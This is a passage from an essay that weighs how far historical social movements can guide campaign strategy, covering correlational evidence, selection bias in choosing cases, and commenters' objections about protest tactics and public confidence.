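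These findings are useful as hypotheses, but they don't prove much. The causation behind the link with corporate campaigns could run backwards, if movements turn to companies when they cannot persuade legislators. Harris himself cites other evidence that corporate campaigns for farmed animals are highly cost-effective. Some of the correlations could also easily be due to chance. Forty-three measures form 903 pairs, and about 45 of those would look statistically significant even if none of the measures were related. Harris did not test every pair, and he left out some significant results that he thought were misleading. He says the statistics were only one input to his conclusions.

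The quality of the case studies also limits the result. Some came from Animal Charity Evaluators' *Social Movement Analysis*, which the organisation has discontinued because the project no longer reflects the quality of its research. The organisation also regretted that some of its studies did not examine how animal advocacy and other movements affected one another. If one movement helped another to win, the two should not count as separate evidence.

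### Four objections

Some readers of *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* thought Özden had given up on history too easily. One, D0TheMath, argued that movements won for reasons strategists can study, such as their likely allies and enemies. In this commenter's view, civil rights protesters peacefully broke unjust laws, and the violent response showed everyone what was wrong with those laws. D0TheMath considered throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting counterproductive because the climate activists who do it break a law that nobody thinks is unjust.

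He is right that reasons are valuable, and matching cases on target and opponents is one way to use them. But a convincing explanation of why a tactic must fail still needs checking against results, as his own example shows. When another reader asked for evidence that the soup had backfired, Michael Dickens, who had recently reviewed the research on protests, replied that there was little evidence and that it pointed weakly the other way. Özden added that luck, timing and personal connections matter, so a campaign can do everything right and still lose.

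Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that there is no great literature for her to follow. She bases most of her decisions on her own model of the world, and expects conditions specific to AI and her own leadership style to matter more than which approach is best in general. The worked example partly supports her, because when past cases are weak evidence, the final figure depends mostly on what the strategist believed at the start.

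That makes it important to test the starting belief. As a student, Meyer declined to join the movement against nuclear weapons because he was sure it would never reach many people. He based this on a local weekly vigil that drew fewer than ten. The march to Central Park took place two years later. Someone who relies on a model of present conditions can at least write down its predictions, such as the turnout at the next march or the number of legislators who will back a bill, and check them.

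Adding failures to the list can also introduce a new bias, because people tend to remember the dramatic ones. In the invented example, a failure picked because it failed is even weaker evidence than a winner picked because it won. If the failed movement used the tactic, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, and the strategist's belief barely falls below 30%. Adding one notorious defeat to a famous victory therefore corrects almost nothing. Failures seldom have a single cause, and people who focus on one can overreact. Harris cites the historian Richard Evans, who argues that British politicians' attempts to learn from the appeasement of Hitler contributed to their disastrous attack on Egypt in 1956.

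Campaigners may harm their cause by expressing this much doubt in public. Ian Turner suggested in reply to Özden that groups might weigh their strategies carefully in private and then project confidence, since opponents exploit uncertainty and volunteers need something to rally behind. Meyer agrees that organisers, unlike analysts, have to maintain a sense of possibility. But a group or its donors may come to believe its publicity. The group can reduce that risk by expressing confidence in the cause without claiming that history has proved the tactic, and by showing donors the whole list of past campaigns, including the ones that lost.
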